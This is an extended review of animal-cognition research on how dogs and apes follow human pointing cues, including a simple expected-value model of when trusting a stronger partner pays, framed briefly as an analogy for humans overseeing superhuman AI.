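# Animal trust in human partners and its lessons for overseeing superhuman AI

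## What it means for an animal to trust and gain from a human

A dog that does not know which of two cups hides food will often go to the cup a person points at. Bräuer, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, tested this with hunting dogs in rural Germany, Mongolia, Madagascar, Vanuatu and the Peruvian Amazon. An experimenter hid the food behind a screen, called the dog's name and pointed, and the owner let the dog go. The dogs chose the right cup on 59 to 76 per cent of trials, depending on the country. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the results from Vanuatu and Peru were too uncertain to rule it out.

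Dogs are the most studied animals that deal with humans in this way. Others include horses, great apes and honeyguides, African birds that lead people to bees' nests. In each case one party, the stronger partner, plans further ahead and understands more about cause and effect than the other, the weaker partner. The dog in the experiment cannot work out why a stranger would hide food and then reveal where it is, but it eats more often if it follows the stranger's guidance. How can a weaker partner gain from a stronger one whose reasoning it cannot follow, without being exploited?

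People who study AI oversight are interested in this question because humans increasingly rely on systems whose work they cannot fully check, and may become the weaker partner. Animals that live with humans are among the few cases of a weaker party that has long dealt with a much stronger one and often done well.

### Trust, benefit and exploitation

Here, an animal trusts a human when it acts on the human's cue or presence at some risk to itself and without checking first. This definition describes behaviour and assumes no particular thoughts. For example, a dog shows trust if it walks straight to the cup a person points to, but not if it sniffs both cups before choosing that one. The dog may take the pointing as a message or may only have learned that hands lead to food. The definition covers both cases because the dog loses the same amount if the person points to the wrong cup.

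Benz-Schwarzburg, Monsó and Huber (2020) reach a similar view from ethics in *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs*. In their account, a dog can have a trusting relationship without understanding trust as a norm or grasping what others think. They see the relationship as one of trust because the dog has made itself vulnerable, giving whoever it trusts the power to exploit that trust.

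An animal benefits from a human if it is better off than it would have been without that human. Bräuer and colleagues suggest that the first dogs gained food from human camps and protection from predators, while people probably got help with hunting. Biologists call a relationship from which both species gain a mutualism. Establishing that one exists requires adding up all its effects, and Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) point out in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* how hard that is. For example, farming gave people more carbohydrates, but it also gave them worse teeth and new diseases, most likely including measles, which seems to have come from a cattle virus. It is similarly easy to count the food an animal gets and overlook the restrictions on its movement and mating.

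Animals that depend on people raise a further difficulty. Benz-Schwarzburg and colleagues note that household dogs rely on their owners for survival. If the comparison is always with life without any human, almost any treatment that keeps such a dog alive counts as a benefit. Exploitation therefore needs a narrower comparison, in which the stronger partner exploits the weaker one when it uses the weaker one's trust to leave it worse off than it would have been without that trust. Suppose a man calls over a friendly stray, feeds it, and then catches it to sell. Even if the stray has gained from people all its life, he has exploited it, because a warier dog would have stayed away and remained free. An owner who points at the wrong cup by mistake makes the dog miss a treat but has not exploited it.

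This definition leaves out much that ethicists care about. Benz-Schwarzburg and colleagues imagine a dog called Frida, whose owner keeps her indoors all her life for her own safety, with good food, a soft bed and plenty of toys. They argue that Frida is happy but does not have a good life, since she never gets to explore, meet other animals or cope with a challenge. This can be true even if nobody has used her trust against her. The absence of exploitation is therefore a minimal standard, and observers can often check whether it is met by asking what a less trusting animal would have got.

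### Domestication, taming and habituation

Animals can lose their fear of people through quite different processes, whose everyday names overlap in meaning. Domestication is genetic change in a population over generations of living with humans and, in most familiar cases, being bred by them. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, insist that the change must be heritable and must happen to a population. Taming happens to an individual within its lifetime, and its offspring are not born tame.

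Taming and domestication can each occur without the other. People can tame individual wolves to some extent, according to *Searching where the treasure is*, but wolves are not tame as a species. Breeding gives an animal only the potential to be tame, and no animal becomes tame without contact with people. Working elephants are the standard example of taming without domestication. *The Australian dingo* quotes the geographer Jared Diamond, who described both Hannibal's war elephants and modern Asian work elephants as tamed wild individuals, not members of a domestic population.

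Researchers disagree about how to define domestication. Lord and colleagues would call a population domestic if it can no longer sustain itself outside a human-made environment. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, replies that this definition includes bed bugs and house sparrows but excludes racehorses and broiler chickens. He adds that a species could become "domestic" overnight, without genetic change, if humans destroyed the rest of its habitat. Kohl's objection seems right for the study of trust. Bed bugs depend completely on people but do not rely on human cues. The important question for trust is whether a readiness to rely on humans can pass from parent to offspring, and only a genetic definition addresses it.

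Habituation is the loss of fear through repeated harmless exposure. In *The Habituation Process in Two Groups of Wild Moor Macaques (Macaca maura)*, Hernández Tienda, Majolo and colleagues (2022) followed two groups of wild monkeys on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi for about 120 days each. They never fed or touched the monkeys, never approached closer than ten metres, and backed off when an animal showed distress. The monkeys gradually fled and gave alarm calls less often, and ignored the researchers more often. By the end, the researchers could stand 25 metres from the centre of a group without frightening it. Other species take longer. *Risk perception and terrestriality in primates* gives five months to two years for baboons and at least two to five years for great apes. Even then, the animals may not be indifferent to their observers, according to *Habituation is not neutral or equal*.

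A habituated monkey that keeps feeding while people stand nearby trusts their presence in a thin sense. Its only gain is the time it no longer spends running away. It also takes on a risk, because the next person it meets may be a hunter. Hernández Tienda and colleagues list poaching and disease among the dangers of habituation, and they began only after securing funds to keep monitoring the area.

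### Different strengths

"Weaker partner" means weaker at planning and understanding, but the animal can be far better at other things. Dogs rely largely on smell, which humans are poor at. The animal also often knows something the human does not.

Bräuer and colleagues tested this reversed case with the same hunting dogs. The dog watched an experimenter put food in one of four cups that hung out of its reach. The owner, who had been out of sight, then returned and had to choose the right cup by watching the dog. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Owners in Vanuatu were right on 82 per cent of trials, those in Madagascar on 65, and those in Germany, Mongolia and Peru on 56, 48 and 43. The researchers attributed the Vanuatu result to the way people there hunt wild pigs in dense forest, where success depends on reading the dog. The human follows the dog's cue but remains the stronger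 partner in the sense that matters for exploitation, because the human decides what happens to the pig and the dog.

### The object choice task

Most of the evidence on how animals use human cues comes from one kind of experiment, the object choice task. An experimenter hides food in one of two or more containers, a person signals where it is, and the animal chooses a container. ManyDogs 1 was the first multi-site collaborative study to run this task with dogs. Twenty research sites in eight countries followed a single protocol, tested 704 dogs, and got complete behavioural data from 455.

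*Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The dog first eats food it can see on the floor, then finds food under cups, so it learns that cups can hide food. Next it watches the experimenter put food under one of two cups, and it must choose correctly on four out of six consecutive trials to continue. In the test, a screen blocks the dog's view while the experimenter places the food. The experimenter removes the screen, slides one cup to each side, gets the dog's attention, points across the body at the correct cup for two seconds and withdraws the hand. A handler then releases the dog.

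Each dog does this eight times with ostensive cues, which signal that a message is meant for the receiver. The experimenter looks at the dog, says its name and adds "look!". The dog does another eight trials with an experimenter who looks at the floor and clears their throat. If dogs take pointing as communication, they should follow it more readily with the ostensive cues. If they have only learned to associate hands with food, the cues should make little difference.

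With two cups, the chance level is 50 per cent. A dog that followed the pointing gesture on half the trials and guessed on the rest would average 75 per cent, so scores that look modest can still reflect a good deal of following. Single dogs are hard to judge, so most findings concern groups. In *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication*, a dog had to get all six trials right before its own score counted as better than chance. A dog that only guessed would do this once in 64 attempts, but would get five or more right about once in nine.

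Dogs in pointing experiments might find the food by smell. To control for this, experimenters can rub both containers with the food, as those in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* did with sausage. They can also add trials in which one cup holds food and nobody points. ManyDogs 1 did this, and without a point the dogs chose correctly 51 per cent of the time. Bergquist and Horowitz (2026), in *From Control to Clue*, doubt that such trials show as much as researchers assume. By then a dog has had up to 16 trials with a pointing human, and it may take the missing point to mean that no help is coming, without realising that it could use smell instead. When Bergquist and Horowitz laid a scented string from the correct cup towards the dog and an unscented string from the other, dogs chose correctly on 62.5 per cent of trials, against 73.4 per cent with a point. So dogs can use smell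 in this setting if the experimenter makes it part of the task. Trials without a point are still fair evidence that dogs do not find the food by smell unprompted, but many experiments lack even this control. In a review that Bergquist and Horowitz cite, only 56 of 481 studies of dog cognition mentioned any control for odour.

A second worry is that the owner, who holds the dog, gives the answer away. The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading small movements of the people who questioned him. To test whether the owner's knowledge alone can steer the dog, one group in that study had owners who knew where the food was and an experimenter who did not point. Bergquist and Horowitz had owners wear dark sunglasses.

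Another limit, which no control removes, is that the task measures only whether animals will follow a human when following carries almost no risk. The experimenter normally points to the right cup every time, and a dog that goes to the wrong one loses only a snack.

### When following pays

Simple arithmetic shows how much that matters. Let r be the chance that the human's cue is right, and q the chance that the animal would succeed alone. Let G be what it gains by success, L what it loses by an honest mistake of its own, and M what it loses when a wrong cue misleads it. Following the cue is better on average if

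rG − (1 − r)M > qG − (1 − q)L

The left side is the average result of following, and the right side is the average result of acting alone. The rule states only which behaviour leaves the animal better off. The animal does not have to calculate anything, because learning or natural selection could bring its behaviour into line with the rule.

Suppose a dog is choosing between two cups, with G = 1, L = 0 and q = 0.5, and the human's cue is right 90% of the time (r = 0.9). If a wrong cue does no harm (M = 0), following yields 0.9 and guessing yields 0.5, so the dog should follow. If a wrong cue instead leads into a trap ten times as bad as the food is good (M = 10), following yields 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and guessing still yields 0.5. The dog should then ignore the cue, even though the human is as accurate as before. Following and guessing are equally good at M = 4.

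The value of q depends on the animal's own abilities. If a dog on a fresh scent trail would find the food by itself 95 times out of 100, it does better to ignore a human who is right 90 times out of 100, even if wrong cues are harmless. A human's help is worth most when the animal's own senses and experience give it little information, which is also when the animal is least able to check the human's cues.

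A good track record, meaning that the informant's cues have usually been right in the animal's experience, is therefore not enough when betrayal does great harm. With M = 10, the human would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time before the animal gained by following the cues, and with M = 100, more than 99.5 per cent. Few animals could learn from experience that a human is this reliable. A human who is right only 90 per cent of the time will still give 20 correct cues in a row in about one of every eight runs of 20.

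The rule also assumes that every wrong cue causes the full loss M, which overstates the harm from a human who simply makes mistakes. If only one wrong cue in ten is a trap and the rest are harmless slips, the average loss from a wrong cue falls from 10 to 1, following yields 0.8, and the dog should follow after all. The right choice can therefore depend on why the human sometimes gives wrong cues, which the animal cannot learn from a run of correct ones.

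## How dogs follow human pointing

In the late 1990s researchers found that pet dogs can locate hidden food by following a pointing hand. Miklósi and colleagues published one of the first experiments in 1998, and many others have since repeated it. Kaminski and Nitzschner reviewed the results in *Do dogs get the point?* (2013). Dogs usually succeeded from the first trial and did not improve, so they were not learning the gesture during the experiment. They also chose correctly when the person stood behind the empty cup and pointed to the other one, so they were not just going to the cup nearest the person.

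In 2002, Hare and colleagues found that dogs did better than both chimpanzees and wolves at following human gestures. The result for chimpanzees was more surprising, because they otherwise have a sophisticated understanding of others' states of mind. Kaminski and Nitzschner concluded that dogs use human gestures outstandingly well compared with other animals. Ten years later, dogs scored barely above chance in the largest test of that ability.

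### Kinds of point

How people point may be part of the explanation. A near point ends close to the cup, while a far point ends more than about 50 centimetres away. The experimenter can hold the point until the dog has chosen, or point briefly and withdraw the arm before the dog sets off. The experimenter can also use the arm on the same side as the cup or reach across the body with the other arm.

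If the experimenter keeps pointing with a hand close to the correct cup, a dog may choose that cup only because the hand is next to it. Researchers call this local enhancement, meaning that something draws the animal's attention to a place and the animal goes there without treating the gesture as being about anything. A brief point from a distance makes this less likely, because no hand is near the cup when the dog starts walking, but the dog may still be heading for the place the arm drew its attention to a moment earlier.

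Pointing across the body makes the arm harder to see. In a 2007 experiment by Lakatos and colleagues, the pointer's finger stayed within the outline of her body, and 14 dogs still chose correctly on 60 per cent of trials. Other domestic animals seem to need plainer cues. According to Kaminski and Nitzschner, horses and goats can use a point if they see the arm move or if the person taps the container, but they have trouble when the arm stays still.

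### The ManyDogs result

The ManyDogs consortium chose a brief point across the body, with the finger stopping about 30 centimetres from the cup. The experimenter did not look at the cup while pointing. Espinosa, Stevens and colleagues predicted in *ManyDogs 1*, the full 2023 report of the study, that dogs would follow the point after ostensive cues but choose at random if the experimenter only cleared their throat before pointing.

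The 455 dogs in the analysis chose correctly on 53 per cent of trials with ostensive cues and on 52 per cent without them, against 51 per cent in the smell control, where nobody pointed. With so many dogs, the first two results are statistically distinguishable from guessing, but the effects are very small. A dog that followed the point on 6 per cent of trials and guessed on the rest would score 53 per cent. The difference between the two pointing conditions was well within the range expected by chance, and only one of the 20 sites had a detectable difference.

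Many dogs seem to have kept choosing the same side. About 78 per cent clearly favoured the left or the right cup, although they had been willing to visit both during the warm-up. Always choosing one side earns food about half the time, while following the point would have earned it on all 16 trials. The average dog got between eight and nine pieces, and the dogs did not improve as the trials went on.

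There is little sign that this average hides a minority of skilled followers. Dogs that followed reliably should have done well on both odd- and even-numbered trials, but the correlation between scores on the two sets was only 0.07. Dogs that did better in one pointing condition tended to do better in the other, though that correlation was also modest, at 0.26.

The consortium had piloted the same procedure with 61 dogs in Vienna. Those dogs scored 60 per cent with ostensive cues, 53 per cent without them and 46 per cent in the smell control. This was roughly the pattern the researchers had predicted, but the larger study did not reproduce it.

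The main study lost many of its dogs. Of the 704 tested, 235 did not finish all the trials, and another 14 sessions had experimental errors. Earlier studies with similar pointing gestures lost between none and 18 per cent of their dogs, though they may have counted dropouts differently. Testing conditions could also have lowered the scores of the dogs that stayed, because many sites reported that dogs were more anxious than before the COVID-19 pandemic and some experimenters wore face masks.

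The other problem is that the people holding the dogs could have raised scores by giving away the food's location. They were supposed to close their eyes while the experimenter hid the food and pointed, but at 12 of the 20 sites they kept their eyes open. Eight sites reported that a handler had seen where the food was on at least one trial. Espinosa and colleagues compared sites where handlers could have seen the food with the others and found no measurable difference in scores.

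They suspect that this particular gesture was hard to notice, and do not conclude that dogs cannot follow pointing. They also warn that comparing ostensive and non-ostensive cues means little when dogs barely followed either. This seems right, because if dogs ignore nearly all points, there is almost no following for eye contact to increase.

The kind of point cannot fully explain the result, though. Lakatos and colleagues (2009) and Pongrácz and colleagues (2013) also had experimenters point briefly across the body without looking at the cup. Their points were harder to follow in other ways, with the finger 120 centimetres from the cup and the arm out for only one second, yet their dogs scored about 70 per cent. Espinosa and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured positive results. Espinosa and colleagues had registered their methods and analysis before collecting data, which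 made it harder to present a weak result as a strong one. In a comparison they cite, 44 per cent of studies registered this way reported positive findings, against 96 per cent of ordinary studies. The early literature probably overstated how readily dogs follow a point, although nobody can yet say by how much.

### Hunting dogs and street dogs

Most of the dogs in these experiments were pets in Europe and the Americas. The hunting dogs that Bräuer and colleagues tested in five countries lived quite differently. Their scores, from 59 per cent in Vanuatu to 76 per cent in Germany, did not differ significantly between countries. In Peru only eight dogs completed valid trials, which may be why their average of 67.9 per cent could still have come from guessing.

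These scores are well above the ManyDogs average, but the dogs were not the only difference between the experiments. Bräuer and colleagues describe their gesture as a near point with the same-side arm, although they call it a far point in their discussion. Some dogs in Peru, Vanuatu and Madagascar could not take part because they were not used to being held or to eating from cups, so the dogs tested were a selected group. The result therefore supports the view that dogs in very different societies can follow an easy point, but it does not show that hunting dogs are better at it than pets.

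The same researchers expected dogs with a closer bond to their owners to follow pointing better. They scored each relationship from the owner's answers about their feelings for the dog and about activities such as playing, walking and grooming. The score did not predict how well the dog did. This was a weak test, because most owners reported a close bond and the scores varied little outside Peru. A stranger also did the pointing in every country, so the test could not show whether dogs follow their own owners more readily when the bond is close.

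Free-ranging dogs in India take a greater risk when they approach a person, whichever bowl they choose. They have no owners and live on the streets, mostly by scavenging, and people both feed and beat them. *Free-Ranging Dogs Are Capable of Utilizing Complex Human Pointing Cues* (Bhattacharjee, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that found humans cause 63 per cent of early-life deaths among these dogs.

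In that study, one experimenter put raw chicken in one of two covered bowls and rubbed chicken inside the other. A second experimenter, who did not know which bowl held the chicken, set the bowls down in front of the dog and pointed at one of them at random from about half a metre away. He either held the point or withdrew his arm after a second or two. The main result was based on each dog's first choice.

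Only about half the dogs approached the bowls, although all of them had just taken food from a similar bowl. Of those that did, 24 out of 30 went to the indicated bowl when the experimenter kept pointing, and 23 out of 29 when he pointed only briefly. Without a point, only 6 of 20 dogs chose the bowl with the food, so smell does not explain the result. Most of the dogs that stayed away showed signs of anxiety, such as a tucked tail or heavy panting. Of the 14 anxious dogs that did approach, 9 still followed the point.

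Among the street dogs that approached, 80 per cent followed the pointing. Of all 120 dogs, including those that stayed away, 47 (39 per cent) went to the indicated bowl. Fear seems to affect a dog's willingness to approach a stranger much more than its readiness to use the stranger's cue.

Near points gave a different result. In *Free-ranging dogs show age related plasticity*, Bhattacharjee, Dev N. and colleagues (2017) had a person bend down and hold a finger 10 to 15 centimetres from one bowl. Of the adult dogs that approached, 52 per cent chose that bowl, as did 54 per cent of juveniles and 78 per cent of pups. If dogs followed points mainly because of local enhancement, the near point should have been easier for adults too. The researchers suggest that a stranger bending over the food looks threatening. They also say that people in India often throw food to street dogs from a distance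 and point to where it lands, so a far point may be more familiar. The near and far results come from separate experiments, and the statistical evidence for a difference is weak.

The table below compares these results. The last column gives the share of trials on which dogs would have had to follow the point to get their score, if they guessed on the rest.

| Study | Dogs | Point | Choices of the indicated container | Implied rate of following |
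|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa and colleagues, main study | 455, mostly pets | Brief, across the body, 30 cm from cup | 52–53% | 4–6% |
| Espinosa and colleagues, pilot | 61 pets | The same | 53–60% | 6–20% |
| Pongrácz and colleagues | 46 | Brief, across the body, 120 cm from cup | 69% | 38% |
| Bräuer and colleagues | Hunting dogs in five countries | Near, same-side arm | 59–76% | 17–51% |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2017 | Street dogs, adults that approached | Near, held | 52% | 4% |
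| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2020 | Street dogs, adults that approached | Far, held or brief | 79–80% | 58–60% |

### The Clever Hans problem

A dog that goes to the correct cup may be responding to signals that people give unintentionally, as the horse Clever Hans did, rather than to the pointing. Dogs in pointing experiments usually sit right in front of their owners, who could guide them by touch or by a change in breathing.

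Researchers in Vienna tested this in *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* by changing what owners believed. They put food in both pots on every trial, so a dog would find food whichever pot it chose, but told the owners that only one pot held any. The experimenter pointed briefly from a distance, using the arm on the same side as the pot. One group of owners wore blindfolds and earphones. Another group heard that dogs normally follow pointing and that theirs should do so. A third heard that the experimenter would always point to the empty pot, and that the dog was supposed to ignore her and use its nose. The researchers asked all the owners not to influence their dogs.

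Dogs in these three groups followed the point about equally often, and more often than chance. A fourth group saw no pointing and chose at random, even though the owners thought they knew which pot held the food. The owners seem to have believed what they were told, since those who thought their dogs should ignore the point later underestimated how often the dogs had found food. The study included 69 dogs, so it could have missed a small effect of owners' expectations, but those expectations clearly do not explain most point-following.

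In a second experiment, owners openly tried to direct their dogs with gestures, words and pushes. When the experimenter didn't point, 10 of 16 dogs reliably went where the owner sent them. Only 2 of 15 did when the experimenter, a stranger to the dogs, had finished pointing to the other pot seconds earlier. The experimenter's gesture roughly cancelled out the owner's instruction.

The Vienna experiments did not test for unintended cues from the person pointing, who knew the purpose of the study. The Indian street experiments partly address this problem. The person pointing could not have given away the location of the food, because he did not know it, but he may have leaned or turned towards the bowl he was pointing at. A dog that follows his shoulders instead of his finger is still relying on a human cue, so the difference matters little for whether the dog trusts him. It matters more for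 explaining how the dog understands the gesture.

### Association, information or command

Researchers have proposed three accounts of why dogs follow human pointing. A dog may have learned that food turns up near human hands (the association account). It may instead take the gesture as a message about where something is (the information account) or as an order to go somewhere (the command account).

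These accounts have different implications for trust. A dog that has learned an association should gradually stop following points once hands no longer predict food. A dog that takes points as information can weigh them against what it has seen or smelled. A dog that takes them as orders may go to a cup even when it knows the cup is empty, which would make it the easiest to mislead.

Some evidence fits the association account well. Dogs ignore a wooden stick or a mechanical arm that points at a cup, as they might if they had learned about human hands in particular. But the simplest version of the account doesn't easily explain the results of a fetching task that Kaminski and Nitzschner describe. Two objects lay behind the dog, and a person in front of it pointed to the one she wanted. The dog could not see the objects and the person's hand at the same time. Dogs still brought the right object,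 while chimpanzees ignored the gesture.

Scheider, Grassmann and colleagues (2011), in *Domestic Dogs Use Contextual Information and Tone of Voice*, tested the association account by having an experimenter point at an empty patch of floor. Before each trial, the dog explored the room, where half the dogs found a piece of food and the others found none. The dog left, came back a minute later, and saw the experimenter point at the empty patch while looking back and forth between it and the dog. She said "da!", German for "there!", in a friendly, high-pitched voice on half the trials and in a commanding one on the rest. Other dogs heard the same words but saw no pointing gesture.

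Dogs that had found food in the room searched longer on the side the experimenter pointed to, while dogs that had found none showed no preference. If a hand alone meant food to them, both groups should have favored that side. The result also counts against a simple version of the command account, in which pointing is an order to go somewhere, because dogs should follow such an order whether or not there has been food in the room.

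Dogs also searched more often when the experimenter pointed and spoke in a friendly voice. When she used a commanding voice, they sat or lay down for longer, and more often on the side she had indicated. Their response to the commanding voice suggests that dogs can take a point as part of an order if it comes in the right tone. The increase in searching is harder to interpret, since a high-pitched voice may just excite dogs and make them more active.

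Kaminski, Schulz and Tomasello (2012), in *How dogs know when communication is intended for them*, varied whether the person making the gesture looked at the dog, looked at someone else or had her back turned. In one comparison, which Kaminski and Nitzschner describe, she either pointed at a cup on purpose or stretched out her arm in much the same way to check her watch. Dogs followed the point and ignored the other movement. They also followed a person whose back was turned if she spoke to them in a high-pitched voice, so eye contact was not essential. Dogs appear to need some sign that the gesture is for them. Téglás, Gergely and colleagues (2012), in *Dog's gaze following is tuned to human communicative signals*, reached a similar conclusion about how dogs follow a person's gaze.

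This sensitivity could support either the information or the command account. Kaminski and her co-workers favour the command account because dogs did not use the gesture when the person looked at a human companion while indicating the cup, even though it was just as informative to a watching dog. Children of 14 months do use gestures meant for somebody else. Dogs would have reason to do the same if they took pointing as information, but could ignore the gesture if they took it as an order to another person. Kaminski and Nitzschner also cite evidence that dogs often follow a point to a container they could have known was empty, and that they follow some cues more readily from their owner than from a stranger. They propose that people bred dogs for herding and hunting to treat gestures as directions for where to move, which would not require dogs to understand what the person knows or intends.

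The ManyDogs result does not settle the dispute, because the dogs followed pointing too rarely for its comparisons to distinguish the accounts. The lack of any benefit from ostensive cues appears to favour the association account, and Espinosa and colleagues had said in advance that they would read such a result that way. But a dog that had firmly learned to expect food near hands should have followed far more often than these dogs did, and so should a dog that felt bound to obey. The researchers also expected dogs rated more trainable by their owners to do better if dogs treat points as orders, but they did not. Throat-clearing may also have worked as a signal itself, since an earlier study found that clapping before a point could increase following too.

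The owner-sending experiment in Vienna is hard to explain with the command account. If dogs simply obeyed the latest order, the owner's push and spoken command should have overridden an unfamiliar experimenter's earlier gesture. Perhaps the dogs had learned during the warm-up that the experimenter provided food, which would make them more likely to follow her signals on any of the accounts.

The evidence counts most strongly against the idea that dogs follow any hand anywhere because they associate hands with food. It also gives little support to the idea that dogs understand pointing as people do, because they should then be able to use a point meant for somebody else, and they fail to. The idea that dogs treat pointing as a command explains this failure best, but it has to allow for dogs ignoring the command when they have no reason to expect food. A more elaborate learned rule could explain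 both findings if dogs go where the hand indicates only when the person is addressing them and food has turned up in that place before. Scheider and colleagues accept that dogs in their experiment may have learned a rule like this, and the eye-contact experiments do not rule it out either.

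## Why apes often ignore helpful human cues

Chimpanzees did worse than dogs at following human gestures in the 2002 comparison, although they know a good deal about what others can see. They follow another individual's gaze to distant places and around barriers, and look back and try again if they find nothing there (Tomasello, 2006, *Why Don't Apes Point?*). They sometimes hide their approach from a person competing with them for food (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006, *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding*). Yet when a person points to the container that holds food, chimpanzees often choose at random.

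Tomasello describes a 1997 experiment in which one person hid food in one of three containers. A second person, the helper, first showed the apes where the food was by tilting the right container towards them, so they could learn his role. He then pointed instead, looking back and forth between the ape and the container. The apes were attentive and wanted the food, but as a group they did no better than chance, while two-year-old children did well.

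### Do apes expect help?

According to Tomasello, apes follow the direction of a pointing gesture without grasping that someone is trying to inform them. Most people would be baffled if a stranger in the street pointed at a building, unless both knew that one of them was looking for a dentist's office. A child in the experiment seems to assume a similar shared understanding, that the child is looking for the toy and the person pointing is helping. An ape looks where the person is pointing and sees a closed container, but has no particular reason to think that it matters.

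Chimpanzees may get little chance to learn to assume that others' cues are meant to help, because they mostly compete with each other over food. Captive apes often point at food to get people to hand it to them, but in 2006 Tomasello knew of no reliable observation of one ape pointing for another.

This hypothesis has a strong and a weak form, and researchers do not always separate them. In the strong form, apes cannot understand that someone is giving them information to help them. In the weak form, they can understand this but do not expect it when food is at stake. Only the weak form is about trust, and it predicts that apes will start to follow pointing gestures after enough experience with helpful people.

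### Cues from rivals and cues from helpers

If apes fail because they do not expect help, they should do better with a cue that makes sense without that expectation. Hare and Tomasello (2004) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks*. In one condition, a person helpfully pointed at the container with the food. In another, the person first competed with the chimpanzee for food, then reached for the container through a hole but could not get to it. The outstretched arm looked much the same in both conditions, but the chimpanzees found the food only when the person was reaching for it. They may have inferred that a rival who reaches for a container wants what is inside.

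However, the competitive version also differed in that chimpanzees had to open a transparent panel before they could choose, according to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. This extra step may have prevented hasty choices and given them more reason to watch the person first.

In *Apes’ and children’s understanding of cooperative and competitive motives*, Herrmann and Tomasello (2006) made the conditions more alike by having the person address the ape in both. They tested ten chimpanzees and two bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. One experimenter began by letting the ape take pieces of banana, while another kept pulling the banana away as the ape approached. Each then hid food under one of two cups on separate tables. The friendly experimenter called the ape's name, pointed at the correct cup from 80 to 100 centimetres away and said "Look here". The unfriendly one held out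 her palm towards the correct cup, said "No, don't take this one" and turned her back. The plan was to give each ape ten trials of each kind, but three apes stopped early.

The apes chose correctly on 56 per cent of trials when the experimenter pointed helpfully, which is not reliably better than guessing, and on 69 per cent when the experimenter forbade them to take the food. Nine of the twelve apes did better with the prohibition.

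With the helpful point, nine apes scored exactly 50 per cent. If the apes had guessed afresh on every trial, only about three should have done so. Like many dogs in the ManyDogs study, most of these nine probably kept choosing the same side, which held the food on exactly half the trials. Two other apes scored 90 per cent, which is evidence against the claim that apes in general cannot use a helpful point. With the prohibition, only one ape scored 50 per cent.

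The apes may simply have paid more attention to someone who had been stealing their food. Herrmann and Tomasello accept this as part of the explanation, since they think apes engage more deeply with rivals than with helpers. They also gave the task to children. At 18 months, children showed the same pattern as the apes, and at 24 months they showed the reverse, possibly because they were reluctant to disobey. Yet 18-month-olds had used a helpful point in an earlier study, where the adult kept pointing while they searched. In this study, the adult pointed and then left the room. Because 18-month-olds failed this version of the test even though they can use helpful points, it is risky to conclude from the apes' failure that they lack the concept of help.

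### Apes that do follow points

*Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) found the opposite with 20 bonobos and 20 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries. In the first experiment, a man pointed at one of two visible pieces of banana. For half the apes he was helpful, and they could eat only the piece he pointed at. For the rest he was a competitor, and they could eat only the other piece. In the second experiment, he helped all the apes by pointing at whichever of two bowls had food hidden under it. The last two experiments repeated the first with his hand further away. The table shows how often the apes chose what he pointed at.

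| Experiment | Position of the hand | Food | Chose indicated item, helpful point | Chose indicated item, prohibitive point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm from the item, held | Visible | 69% | 58% |
| 2 | 5 cm from the bowl, held | Hidden | 73% | Not tested |
| 3 | In front of his chest, withdrawn | Visible | 49% | 53% |
| 4 | 25 cm from the item, held | Visible | 57% | 54% |

The apes tended to choose whatever was next to the man's hand, even when he never let them have it. When the hand was far from both items, they ignored it. This looks like local enhancement, so the high scores in the first two experiments do not show that the apes expected help.

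These results conflict less with the Leipzig experiment than the title suggests. In Leipzig the unfriendly experimenter gestured towards the food, so an ape drawn to the place she indicated would choose correctly. In the sanctuaries the competitor gestured towards the wrong piece, and MacLean and Hare suggest that the apes had trouble resisting it once it had caught their attention.

They also filmed where the apes looked, and could code this for 19 of the 40. When the food was hidden and these apes looked at either bowl, they looked first at the indicated one 89 per cent of the time. After looking at it, they chose it only 78 per cent of the time, so on about a fifth of these trials an ape followed the point with its eyes but reached for the other bowl.

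The man's earlier behaviour also mattered. In the first session with hidden food, apes that had known him as a helper chose correctly on 79 per cent of trials, compared with 65 per cent for those that had known him as a competitor. Ten trials later the difference was no longer detectable. The weak form of the hypothesis predicts this, but there is a simpler explanation. The competitor group had just completed 20 trials in which he withheld whatever he pointed at, so they may have learned to avoid the indicated item without forming any view of him.

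Chimpanzees can also respond to pointing when a person wants something from them. Hopkins, Russell and colleagues (2013), in *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?*, gave 35 chimpanzees a small rock and pointed at one of two pipes fixed to the cage. An ape that put the rock into that pipe got a piece of food. In their first session the apes chose the right pipe on 66 per cent of trials, and 30 of them eventually reached 80 per cent in a session. Those 30 then faced three pipes and chose the right one on 71 per cent of trials in their first session, compared with about 33 per cent expected from guessing.

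Hopkins and colleagues were responding to a 2012 paper by Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues, *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, which reported that dogs passed the fetching task and chimpanzees failed it. Nine of the 32 dogs did better than chance individually, and none of the chimpanzees did. But the dogs were a selected group. Hopkins and colleagues point out that more than half of the 73 dogs recruited dropped out for lack of motivation, whereas 20 of 23 chimpanzees finished.

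The pipe task also has limits. The pointing finger was only 5 to 10 centimetres from the end of the pipe, and these chimpanzees were used to trading objects for food. An ape could also succeed by treating the gesture as a request, without thinking that anyone wanted to help it.

A more recent study, *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, 2026), tested whether nine chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda would follow a helpful point from further away. Two boxes stood 150 centimetres apart, and one held tools the ape needed to get grapes. The ape had a key that could open only one box. When the experimenter pointed silently and kept pointing, the apes chose correctly on 53 per cent of trials. When she also called the ape's name and imitated the grunts chimpanzees make around food, they chose correctly on 73 per cent. When she gazed and grunted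 without pointing or calling the ape's name, they chose correctly on 46 per cent.

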